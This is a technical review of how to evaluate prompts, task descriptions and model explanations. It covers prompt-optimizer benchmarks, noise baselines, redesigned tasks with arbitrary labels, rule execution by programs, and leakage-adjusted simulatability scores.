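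None of the optimizers raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved 31.7% of the puzzles with the starting prompt. Two found nothing better in any of three runs and returned the starting prompt. The others averaged between 23.2% and 31.5%, and the lowest average came from a method that only adds solved examples.

Four other models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising 7.6 points from 26.3% to 33.9%. The researchers didn't adjust for the number of tests, but 14 of the 43 comparisons in which the prompt changed were significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

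A better description can explain little of the largest gain, because examples made up about 78% of the winning prompts' text. The one optimizer that changed only the instruction produced two significant gains, of 0.4 and 0.7 points.

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on four tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the executor. Each search tested about 100 candidates on 20 training questions, then scored the winner on 100 held-out questions. The most inflated case in the first table has the same number of candidates and training questions. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the zero-shot prompt. The paper doesn't quote that prompt, so the prompt's score can't be treated as an empty baseline.

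The coin-flip figure combines two different results. On HelpSteer2, where the task is to rate answers against a rubric, all six methods beat the zero-shot prompt on average, and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. On the other three tasks, the searches seem to have done slightly more harm than good. The average change was between −0.2 and −0.8 points, and if all 18 HelpSteer2 runs were above the baseline, 35 of the other 54 (65%) were below it.

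Zhang and colleagues recommend a check before running a full search: write 10 to 20 candidates, score them on 20 held-out questions, and continue only if the best one beats the zero-shot prompt by more than 2 points. The check worked on their four tasks, but picking the highest score inflates the apparent gain. With right-or-wrong marking and independent errors, the best of 10 equally good candidates would appear to gain 17 points on 20 questions. Rescoring the winner and the zero-shot prompt on fresh questions would make the check much more reliable.

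The results also depended on the executor. With Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods improved on HelpSteer2. On another task, four methods improved with Nova Lite, but only one had improved with Claude.

### Movement when nothing has changed

A small gain on fresh items may still be noise from rerunning the executor. Yang and Li measured this noise on several tasks, in addition to the same-day and between-day differences described earlier. Their baseline is a working task prompt.

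On 190 difficult science questions, an optimizer made 28 attempts to improve the prompt and accepted none, so it kept the starting prompt. That prompt scored 87.3% the first time and 88.6% when the researchers scored it again, a gain of 1.3 points with no change to the prompt. In another session 48 hours later, the same prompt scored 65.0%. The researchers traced that drop to a change in how the provider was running the model and excluded the session.

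With qwen3.8-flash as the executor, none of the four families of optimizers tested produced a gain larger than this kind of variation. GEPA, which has a model diagnose failures and rewrite the prompt, gained 0.2 points on a financial task. Another method's score fell from about 67% to about 13% in three of five repeated runs.

On gpt-6, however, GEPA raised the score on the same financial task by 14 points, far more than the noise. Its winning prompt scored 89.1% on the held-out items in one run and 84.4% in a later one, a difference of 4.7 points. The starting prompt scored 70.4%, so the 14-point gain matches the lower score.

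### What a winning prompt has learned

An optimizer that compares the executor's answers with the correct answers could be learning the task from the correct answers. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this by giving the optimizer wrong answers instead. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. The starting prompts were short statements of the task, such as "Answer the given multiple choice question," with fixed rules for the answer format. This baseline contains a little information, and the questions themselves make most of the task clear.

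In one condition, the researchers replaced every correct training answer with a wrong one, or with a random one for the puzzles. The optimizer then often revised the prompt to fix answers that were already correct. This did not significantly lower the final accuracy on any of the three datasets. With 30 runs per condition, the comparison for the simplest version of the search had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Longer training on wrong answers also didn't teach the executor to give them.

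Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step, keeping answers short enough to fit, or not giving up. This advice can be useful, but it contains no information about how inputs map to answers.

Running the search with shuffled labels is also a good control for a description. If it finds a text that does as well on fresh items as one found with the right labels, the gain didn't come from information in the labels about the task. For a hidden rule, such as giving a word's antonym, shuffled labels should make the search fail. Unlike random strings, the control text is fluent and similar in length to the real description, because the same optimizer produces both. The labels used to choose between candidates should be shuffled too, since correct ones could still guide the search.

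Another condition came close to giving uninformative changes an equal number of tries. A model reworded the starting prompt without changing its meaning, and the search tested three rewordings in each of ten rounds on 50 validation questions. The results were no better than the starting prompt on any dataset, though there were only five runs for each. Asking the model to improve the prompt without training examples helped on the science questions and the arithmetic. A search that uses examples should therefore also be compared with this kind of improvement, or it will get credit for advice that needed no examples.

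On the logic puzzles, one version of the optimizer did no better when it tested one new prompt per round and kept it only if it raised the validation score. Testing five per round produced a significant improvement. In that setting, the benefit of validation apparently came from having more chances to find a good prompt rather than from rejecting bad ones.

The researchers then tested one of the best prompts for the puzzles with each of its eight sections removed and with each section alone, running every version five times. The section that stood out was the third, which told the executor never to accept "unknown" as an answer too early, because the puzzles always have definite solutions.

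The prompt's claim that every puzzle can be solved is false, since some can't be and "unknown" is then the correct answer. The claim was added after a second model, acting as critic, wrongly wrote that an unsolvable puzzle had an answer. It raised the score because the executor answered "unknown" too often, and that answer was usually wrong. A search for the highest accuracy can thus select a description that is wrong about the task, even when the gain on fresh items is real. Testing the prompt section by section showed which sentence was responsible for the gain, but a person had to read the sentence to see that it was false.

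### Searches that do find better prompts

There is also good evidence that search can help. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) gives two example prompts that told Llama-3.3-70B to solve a school mathematics problem in steps and put the answer between the same tags. One scored 37.6% on the test set and the other 53.8%. They are not a random pair, but a user who found the second prompt would get a real improvement of 16 points over the first. That improvement wouldn't show that the second prompt describes the task more accurately, because the two prompts give nearly the same instructions.

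In their main comparison, Zehle and colleagues judged optimizers against the average of three unoptimized zero-shot prompts for each dataset, not against an empty run. An average is a steadier baseline than a single prompt, which might be unusually bad. The comparison still favours the optimizer, because it keeps the best of many candidates while the baseline averages good and bad prompts.

A poor starting prompt can make the gain look very large. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), a deliberately defective prompt scored 23.81% on GSM8K. GEPA lowered the score to 13.50%, while the paper's own optimizer raised it to 87.57%, a gain of about 64 points. Much of that gain may come merely from repairing the defect, and an executor with no instruction might have scored far above 23.81%.

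*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest positive result. The paper compares its optimizer, BudgetAPO, with five others on five models and seven benchmarks. Each search could make at most 250 calls to the executor, and each winning prompt was then scored on separate test items. The starting prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." It contained no information about the task, but the benchmark questions still showed much of what the executor had to do.

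That prompt averaged 59.0%. The five existing optimizers reached between 59.8% and 61.5%, and BudgetAPO reached 63.5%. BudgetAPO's gains ranged from 11.8 points on HotpotQA, which asks questions about supplied paragraphs, to 0.8 on a programming benchmark. Another method's gain can be small because it kept the starting prompt, not because it wrote a bad one. GEPA used up its calls and returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs.

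Those unchanged prompts can be used to check the baseline. With Gemma-4-31B on HotpotQA, GEPA returned "You are a helpful assistant." in all three runs and averaged 54.3%, but the reported score for that prompt without optimization is 50.6%. The scores differ because the baseline comes from one run, while each of the three runs drew different test questions. BudgetAPO averaged 74.3%, so its gain on matched questions is about 20 points instead of the 24 measured from the reported baseline, which is still far too large to be noise.

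Liu and colleagues also checked whether the scores used for selection predicted performance on fresh items. For one run of each of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, they scored up to about a dozen candidate prompts on 40 test items. The median correlation between selection and test scores was only 0.20, so the selection scores were far from a precise guide to which prompt was best. Even so, the selected prompt gained an average of 3.9 points over the starting prompt and beat the average of its fellow candidates by a median of 1.7 points.

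A large part of the gain may come from information that the baseline lacked. Every optimizer received a written description of the task, while the executor's starting prompt contained none of it. The winning HotpotQA prompt specifies ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and a score that depends on word overlap with a short answer. Those details probably came from the description. Giving the executor the description directly would be a useful extra baseline, because it would separate the effect of the human-written text from what the search added.

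One recorded HotpotQA run suggests that the format of the answer mattered even more. The first accepted rewrite already described the paragraphs and the scoring and asked for a short answer copied from the text, but it raised the score on the ten selection items only from 46.9% to 48.6%. The next version, which mainly added rules to give the answer exactly once and nothing else, scored 64.0%. Ten items are too few to measure either step well, but the final prompt also raised the score on fresh questions from 50.6% to 68.9%. A contentless prompt with the same format rules might have produced much of that gain.

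The winning prompts did depend on the task. On five of the benchmarks, with GPT-OSS-20B as the executor, a prompt gained an average of 7.1 points on the task it was optimized for and lost 0.3 on the others. This doesn't prove that the prompts describe their tasks, because the random strings in the 2023 study, which described nothing, also lost most of their advantage when Lu and colleagues moved them to other datasets.

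## Building tasks that the executor cannot guess

If an executor scores 95% on film reviews with an empty instruction, a description can raise the score by at most five points. The remedy is to change the task so that its inputs, template and answer options fit several rules, and the executor can learn which one applies only from the description.

One way to guarantee this is to write several versions of the task with the same inputs but different rules. Suppose $K$ versions have $K$ different right answers to every item. Without a description, the executor gets the same prompt in every version, so each answer it gives can be right in at most one of them. If $s_k(\varnothing)$ is its empty score on version $k$, then on average

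$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(\varnothing) \le \frac{1}{K},$$

whatever the executor's habits are. The prompt can't include demonstrations, because they would differ between versions and show which rule applies.

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of each task to test AI agents that operate computers and a simulated robot. For example, one task is to rewrite a draft notification, and each version requires a different letter case. Without the rule for their version, agents succeeded at most 8% of the time.

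### Changing the labels

The simplest way to redesign a sentiment task is to call good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". But an executor with no description will still use the labels normally, so an empty-instruction score of 95% becomes 5% rather than the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the gain from adding a description then comes from overriding the executor's habit. With arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for good reviews and "bar" for bad ones, there is less of a habit to override.

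*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei et al., 2023) tested both designs on models from five families. The models had to learn the labels from 16 demonstrations per class, without a written description. The reversed-label test used six datasets with 100 test items each. The researchers marked the answers against the original labels, so a model that fully adopted the reversal would score 0%.

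The largest InstructGPT model's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversal. The GPT-3 models never fell clearly below chance. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, the versions trained to follow instructions, stayed at chance or above.

When the labels were "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. Instruction training helped with these labels, and the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points. Most executors have had such training, so arbitrary labels are usually a better choice than reversed ones. The models also nearly always learned arbitrary labels better.

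Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, came closer to an execution score by stating the labels in the instruction and giving no demonstrations. They used nine binary classification datasets, with 100 items for each set of labels. The arbitrary labels were pairs such as "foo" and "bar" or "lake" and "river", and each pair was assigned to the two classes both ways. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did almost as well with these labels as with normal ones.

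When the researchers reversed the datasets' label names, both models averaged about 50%, but results varied widely by dataset. On film reviews, GPT-4 lost only 5 points and ChatGPT gained 1. On SICK, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 lost 99 points and ChatGPT lost 96. GPT-4 therefore followed the reversed instruction on at most 1% of the SICK items. Li and colleagues suggest that entailment takes more reasoning than sentiment, and both models did much better on entailment when told to think step by step.

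Executors have even more trouble when many labels are reassigned. When Mishra and colleagues attached each definition to a different label, Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definition on 24.5% of the protest reports and kept the original label on 57%. On the party platforms, which had 49 labels, it followed the new definition on none of 200 items. Fine-tuning smaller models on the original labels made them keep those labels 5 to 29 points more often, so a model fine-tuned on a task is a poor executor for a relabelled version of it.

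Models sometimes follow a label's definition instead of its familiar name. In an example from *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, a model chose whichever label had the definition of "neutral", regardless of the label's name.

### A sentiment task from start to finish

Suppose 200 film reviews are half good and half bad, and the template lists the labels "positive" and "negative" after each one. The redesign takes five steps:

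1. Replace the labels in the template with "foo" and "bar" for every run.
2. Make two versions. In version A, good reviews are "foo" and bad ones "bar", and in version B it is the other way round.
3. Show the describer five labelled reviews from version A and have it write a description. Do the same separately for version B.
4. Write a gold description for each version, such as "Answer 'foo' if the reviewer liked the film and 'bar' if not."
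5. Run the executor on both versions without demonstrations, restrict its output to the two labels, and average the scores.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Text given to the executor | Original labels | Version A | Version B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 95% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| "Classify the review." | 95% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| The describer's text | 96% | 92% | 90% | 91% |
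| Gold description | 96% | 95% | 93% | 94% |

With the original labels, the describer's text scores 1 point higher than the empty instruction. After the redesign, it scores 41 points higher, compared with 44 points higher for the gold description.

The task needs both versions because this executor sorts the reviews by sentiment without being told to and usually picks "foo" for the good ones. GPT-4.1 seems to have sorted messages under invented labels in a similar way in Lin's study. Version A alone would suggest that the task was still easy to guess. But every answer that is right in version A is wrong in version B, so the two scores with an empty instruction always average 50%.

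The new task also demands more of the description. "Decide whether the reviewer liked the film" identifies the original task perfectly well, but here it would score about 50% because it doesn't explain "foo". The redesigned score thus measures whether the description gives the whole rule, including the labels. (Even anonymous class names can leak information, a problem for the next section.)

### Rules over artificial strings

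Inputs can be artificial too. In *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* (Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues, 2022), each input is a string of the letters a and b, and the instruction is a regular expression, a compact notation for a pattern. The executor has to say whether the string fits the pattern. For example, `a*b` means any number of a's followed by one b, so "aab" fits and "aaa" doesn't. But "aab" doesn't fit `(ab)*`, which means "ab" repeated any number of times, so the executor can't determine the answer from the string alone.

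Finlayson and colleagues chose this design because ordinary language is too complex to show clearly which kinds of instruction are hard. The design also largely prevents guessing, though that was not their aim.

After training on 1,000 patterns with 20 strings each, ByT5-Large, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, averaged 97.1% accuracy on 500 new patterns. Each new pattern had about 200 test strings, half of which fitted the pattern, so random guessing would score 50%. The model reached at least 90% accuracy on 89.6% of the new patterns.

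The model did worse on patterns that many strings fit and on those that require a kind of counting, such as whether the number of a's is even. The researchers built a harder set from such patterns and trained the model on similar ones. It then reached 90% accuracy on only 65.6% of the test patterns. A model trained on the original set reached that accuracy on 23.4% of the hard patterns.

Each of these patterns describes its task exactly. About a third of the hard ones would still fail a pass mark of 90% execution accuracy, solely because the executor makes mistakes.

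### Items on which two rules disagree

A task can keep its natural inputs and labels if the test items have different answers under the true rule and the rule an executor would expect. Suppose the true rule is to return the first number in a list. For the list 2, 5, 9, an executor that picks the smallest number is right by luck, because the first number is also the smallest. For 5, 2, 9, the same executor would wrongly return 2.

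Such items also expose wrong descriptions. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle in which a grey shape serves as a template for a coloured one. OpenAI's o3 ignored the template's role and wrote a rule to delete the most frequent colour, which was grey in every demonstration. A test item in which another colour was the most frequent would have shown that the rule was wrong.

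When a task has only two labels, using only items on which the intended rule and the obvious rule disagree creates a new shortcut. Suppose a review counts as "positive" if it praises the acting, regardless of its overall verdict on the film. On reviews where the two judgements differ, an executor that follows the overall verdict scores 0%, but the description "Give the opposite of the overall verdict" scores 100%. If the two judgements agree on half the items and differ on the other half, both wrong rules score 50%.

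Reviews that praise the acting in a bad film may be rare, so a test full of them doesn't show how the executor would do on ordinary reviews. The score on an ordinary sample is worth reporting as well.

### A program in place of the executor

The executor prior disappears if the executor is a program that follows only the description. If the description is "add 's' to each word", the program turns "life" into "lifes", while a language model might silently correct it to "lives".

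*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared a program and a language model as executors of the same rules. The model saw a few solved examples and proposed up to five rules in each of up to three rounds. The researchers kept the rule that fitted the most examples, then applied it to new inputs, first with a program and then with the model that had written it. Neither executor was shown the solved examples when applying the rule.

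The four sets of tasks involved working out which objects set off a machine (ACRE), translating commands in invented words into colour sequences (MiniSCAN), transforming lists of numbers (List Functions), and transforming small coloured grids (MiniARC). The researchers chose artificial tasks partly because a model was less likely to have seen them in training and would have to work out the rule from the examples.

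The program solved every new item on more than 80% of the MiniSCAN tasks when it used GPT-4's rules. When GPT-4 applied its own rules, the figure was close to zero. The table shows the share of individual items that were solved with rules from two other models.

| Rules written by | Applied by | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Program | 71.5 | 29.3 | 42.2 | 4.6 |
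| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.0 | 3.0 | 36.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude 2 | Program | 79.2 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 7.2 |
| Claude 2 | Claude 2 | 75.8 | 4.0 | 36.0 | 3.1 |

The two rows for each describer use the same rules, so the difference comes from the executor. On MiniSCAN, where the executor may have to apply a rule repeatedly within one command, an ordinary execution score would have made Claude 2's rules look almost worthless.

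A program can execute a rule only if the rule is written in a formal notation or something translates it into one. For the list and grid tasks, Qiu and colleagues had a language model translate each English rule into Python. This brings a language model's prior knowledge back in, since the translator could correct a faulty rule or misread a good one. The researchers inspected the code and found that it often matched the rule.

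Some rules are also hard to put into words. On the grids, GPT-4's best rules scored 18.7% when a program applied them, but GPT-4 scored 33.1% when it answered directly from the examples. No simple program can decide whether a reviewer liked a film, so this method can't replace the redesigned labels for sentiment.

### Clear rules that executors still fail to follow

If a redesigned task requires something odd, the executor may fail even when the description is perfect. *Inverse IFEval* measures how often models from 2025 failed on such tasks. One of its eight question types requires a three-sentence answer with one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. Another requires ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. In a third, all the options in a multiple-choice question are wrong, and the model is supposed to point this out.

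| Model (English questions) | Deliberate errors | Unusual format | Faulty question |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | 88.4 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 83.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 56.6 | 57.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 35.7 | 21.7 | 34.8 |

The last column measures something different, because nothing in the prompt tells the model to reject the options. The other two columns are closer to the problem with redesigned tasks, because their instructions state exactly what to do. Good performance on ordinary instructions didn't guarantee success on *Inverse IFEval*. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B ranked 5th on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, but 15th on *Inverse IFEval*.

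Newer work finds similar failures with redefined terms and deliberately wrong methods. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models 30 logic and circuit problems, many of which redefined a familiar operator or component. The models persistently failed to keep to the new definitions. In *MalruleLib* (2026), models must predict the answers of a student who makes a systematic maths mistake, and they struggle even when the prompt states the mistake. One explanation the paper offers is that instruction training teaches models to correct misconceptions rather than imitate them.

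An executor can fail to apply even an ordinary rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One prompt included instructions to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change the answer at the first counterexample. The instructions improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but it still collapsed on long ones.

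Asking the executor about the rule can help locate the failure. In *ICLWorld*, GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the same tasks. It evidently knew the rules, and much of the difficulty was probably in controlling the robot, because it succeeded in 76% of computer tasks. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found a smaller gap in text games, where GPT-5.4-mini was about 27 points more accurate on multi-step procedures when it only had to state the answer than when it had to act it out.

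*ICLWorld* also reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate on computer tasks was 76% under a single rule, but only 38% when it had to succeed under all three rules. Most of this drop could come from having to succeed three times, since three independent attempts with a 76% chance of success would all succeed only 44% of the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the agent often followed a habit instead of the rule.

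### Running the gold description and checking that results carry over

Because of such failures, every redesigned task needs a run with a gold description. With the reversed entailment labels, for example, a describer could state the reversal perfectly and still score about 1% when GPT-4 is the executor. An empty instruction would probably score about the same, since GPT-4 would give the usual labels in both runs. The gain would be close to zero, and without a gold run, the executor's failure would be mistaken for a bad description.

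If the gold description barely beats the empty instruction, the task can't measure descriptions with that executor. The options are to use easier labels, shorter inputs or a stronger executor, and then run the gold description again. Small models are a particular risk. Farajidizaji and Raina found that they often give the true sentiment of a text even when told to give the opposite.

Unfamiliar material can also make the describer's job harder. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the colour names in MiniSCAN with invented words, the accuracy of GPT-4's rules fell from 77% to 72% and that of GPT-3.5's from 29% to 20%, while Claude 2's hardly changed. A program applied the rules in both cases, so the executor didn't cause the drops.

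Results on artificial rules also may not carry over to natural tasks. Finlayson and colleagues expected their findings about hard patterns to apply more widely, but they didn't test this on instructions in ordinary language. The effect of artificial wording is also inconsistent. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), instructions that contradicted common sense clearly lowered ChatGPT's scores, but replacing natural language with a synthetic one raised them more often than it lowered them.

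Anyone comparing describers can check this by pairing each natural task with a redesigned version and ranking the describers on both. A describer that leads only on the redesigned tasks may be better at explaining unfamiliar labels than at describing tasks in general. If it leads only on the natural tasks, the result needs a closer look, because the executor may be filling in what the descriptions leave out.

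## Testing explanations of a model against a no-explanation baseline

Some descriptions, such as "This classifier calls a film review negative whenever it mentions the price," are about a model instead of a task. A simulatability test gives such an explanation to a person or a model and asks them to predict how the classifier will label new reviews. The correct answer is the label the classifier gives, even when that label is wrong.

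The baseline is the same test without the explanation, and a predictor can do very well on it by solving the task itself. If the classifier labels 95% of reviews correctly, a predictor that labels every review correctly will agree with it 95% of the time without knowing anything about the classifier. An explanation can then improve the score only by helping the predictor anticipate the classifier's mistakes.

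Suppose the explained model is right on a share $a$ of the items, and the predictor agrees with it on a share $r$ of those items and a share $w$ of the rest. The predictor's score is

$$S = a\,r + (1-a)\,w.$$

A predictor that solves the task perfectly has $r = 1$ and $w = 0$, so it scores $a$. Choosing test items so that the model is right on exactly half of them lowers this score to 50% and leaves more room for a good explanation to improve it. Using only the model's mistakes would go too far on a two-label task, because it would reward a predictor for always giving the wrong label.

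### A test with as many mistakes as correct predictions

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, ran a balanced test of this kind. The explained models were text classifiers for six datasets: two of film reviews, two of emotions, one of news articles and one of short biographies classified by occupation. Each test used 40 texts, half of which the classifier had misclassified. The researchers used 20 as examples in some prompts and the other 20 as test items, and repeated this with 50 random selections. The predictors were four open language models with at most 15 billion parameters.

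The simplest prompt contained only a description of the classification task and the names of the classes. Another added the 20 examples with the classifier's predictions. The remaining prompts added one of three kinds of explanation:

- concepts, which are lists of words that summarise a pattern in the classifier's internal state, with a note on whether the pattern counts for or against a class;
- attributions, which show how much each word in an example influenced the prediction;
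- rationales, which are written justifications of the predictions on the examples.

A predictor that always gave the true label would score 0.5 on average. The simplest prompt scored above 0.7 on several datasets, although it contained no information about how the classifier behaved. To reach 0.7, a predictor has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches every correct prediction ($0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$). Presumably some of the same texts misled the predictors, or some of the true labels were wrong. Balancing the items therefore doesn't guarantee a baseline of 0.5, and the run without an explanation is still necessary.

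The predictors' tendency to solve the task was clearest on the IMDB film reviews. With the simplest prompt, all four matched the true label more than 90% of the time. They matched the classifier's label only 45% to 53% of the time, whichever prompt they received.

Explanations changed the scores very little. For three of the four predictors, adding concepts to a prompt usually raised the score by one to three points. Attributions helped significantly with only one predictor, and rationales with none. The fourth predictor, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower on average with every kind of explanation, perhaps because it was the weakest of the four. Any two prompts led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time.

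The clearest gains were on groups of emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger, annoyance and neutral. The predictors' scores without explanations were lower on these texts, so explanations could raise them more. The dataset was also hard for the classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.541.

One comparison suggests that the content of an explanation may matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method of finding concepts described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted in favour of the class. Another method gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", which counted against "dentist" and in favour of "physician". The first list fits dentists well, but the second gives almost no help in telling a dentist from a surgeon. Averaged over the three prompts with concepts, both methods scored 0.712 on these biographies.

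A classifier may really rely on odd patterns, so a concept that looks bad may still describe it correctly. But if two very different accounts of a classifier get the same score, the score can't show which is better.

Poché and colleagues told the predictor to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed with that output, but this didn't solve the problem and generally lowered the scores.

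Poché and colleagues propose that the predictors mostly solved the task and that explanations changed their answers only slightly. They caution that their results don't prove the explanations went unused. The explanations may have added little to the predictors' prior knowledge, or the predictors may have failed to use helpful information because classifying the text was easier. They didn't test larger models or models that reason before answering, so their findings may not apply to those.

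A gold explanation would help separate these possibilities. A researcher could build a classifier with a known quirk, such as calling every review that mentions the price negative, and give the predictor that rule. If the score barely rose above the no-explanation baseline, the predictor would be failing to use a correct and useful explanation. A large rise would suggest that other explanations produce small gains because they are weak.

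### Why anonymous class names don't solve the problem

One remedy is to replace the class names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, as an earlier version of this test did. A predictor that recognises a surgeon's biography then has no basis for choosing a label. Without examples or explanations it can only guess, so any improvement must come from the information it receives.

However, that information may only translate the labels. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that merely names the class. It identifies the concept behind Class_0 as "surgeon" but gives no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons or when it gets them wrong. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the predictor, this explanation scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best real method of finding concepts. The best real method therefore gained about 11.6 points over no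 explanation.

With the real class names visible, the same explanation scored only 0.2 points above the baseline. It had helped with anonymous labels only because it revealed which classes they stood for.

In a redesigned task, the description also has to convey what an arbitrary label means, but here the labels are anonymous only for the test. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't stop the leak, since "performs operations" identifies a surgeon just as well. Stating what each label means in every prompt, including the baseline, would remove the advantage from the leak, but the predictor could then solve the task directly again.

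When a test uses anonymous labels, Poché and colleagues recommend also running an explanation that only names the class. If a real explanation scores no higher than this one, its whole gain may come from the names. They also suggest including more of the explained model's mistakes, using tasks that are new or hard to solve from general knowledge, and reporting results separately for each of several predictors.

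### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation written for a single prediction often contains the model's answer, which a task description can't do because it is the same text for every item. For example, a predictor given the explanation "The review is negative because it calls the plot dull" can name the model's answer without reading the review. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed a score that adjusts for this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

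Their predictor answers each item three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it finds the model's answer from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Let $k_i$ be 1 for a leaking explanation and 0 for any other, and let $c_i(x,e)$ and $c_i(x)$ be 1 when the predictor is right with and without the explanation, and 0 when it is wrong. The average gain in each group is

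$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(c_i(x,e) - c_i(x)\big),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of items in the group. The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the two:

$$\mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1\big).$$

In one item, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to: passing out, death or exhaustion. The model chose exhaustion, with the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". This explanation leaks, and the item scores 1 because the predictor was right only with the explanation. Another item is about when people buy more products. The answer was "economic boom", but the human-written explanation, "being able to use", repeats one of the wrong options. This explanation doesn't leak, and the item scores −1 because the predictor was right only without it.

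Giving the groups equal weight prevents leaking explanations from dominating the result just because they are common. By the predictor's estimate, human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time on everyday questions (CommonsenseQA) and 97% on judgements about whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). Hase and colleagues don't regard leaking as a fault in itself, since a good explanation usually makes the answer clear, but they want to know what else the explanation contributes.

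The table shows how much the adjustment matters. It compares people's explanations with those from four systems built on the language model T5. Scores are in percentage points.

| Source of the explanations | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Adjusted score, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, SNLI | Adjusted score, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | 14.7 | 98.4 | 4.3 |
| One model, explaining without seeing its answer | 81.1 | −7.1 | 93.7 | −15.8 |
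| One model, explaining its answer | 92.3 | −1.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Two models, explaining before the answer | 82.2 | 3.8 | 93.9 | 0.6 |
| Two models, with an explanation for every option | 88.5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 6.7 |

On the everyday questions, the system with the highest accuracy (92.3%) has an adjusted score of about zero. On SNLI, predictors were right 93.7% of the time when given explanations with an adjusted score of −15.8. The explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the predictor, but the high accuracy hid this.

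The equal weights also make the score depend heavily on a few items when nearly all explanations leak. Suppose 950 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 2 points, while 50 don't leak and lower it by 20. Accuracy over all 1,000 items rises by 0.9 points, but the adjusted score is −9. One more correct prediction among the 50 would raise the adjusted score by 1 point, compared with about 0.05 for one among the 950. It is therefore best to report each group's size and gain along with the average of the two gains.

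The sorting into groups is also imperfect. With three possible answers, a predictor that gets no information from an explanation will still be right about a third of the time, and the explanation then counts as leaking. As a check, three of the researchers took the predictor's place on 600 items. Their judgements of which explanations leaked correlated at 0.53 with the model's, but the correlation for whether an explanation helped on a given item was only 0.29.

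People's ratings of explanations can't replace this kind of test. Crowd workers rated explanations higher when they gave away the answer, and their ratings didn't track the adjusted score. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had also found that ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped people anticipate a model's output. Explanations clearly helped in very few of their tests. One of these used LIME, a method that estimates the influence of each part of the input, on tabular data.

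### Predicting the answer to a different question

An explanation is less likely to give away the answer if the predictor must predict the model's answer to a different question from the one explained. Mayne and colleagues used tests of this kind for normalised simulatability gain. The predictor sees the model's answer to the first question, with or without the explanation.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. Three language models explained their own answers, and two others acted as predictors. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. It made little difference whether a model wrote its reasoning before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

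Explanations also made the predictors less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. This effect was usually strongest when that answer was wrong, which suggests that the predictors understood some of the explanations' content.

Part of the gain may come from the predictors guessing more often when they have an explanation. They first had to decide whether the model's answer could be inferred, and on one type of question the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. In a test like this, it helps to report how often the predictor guesses separately from how often its guesses are right.

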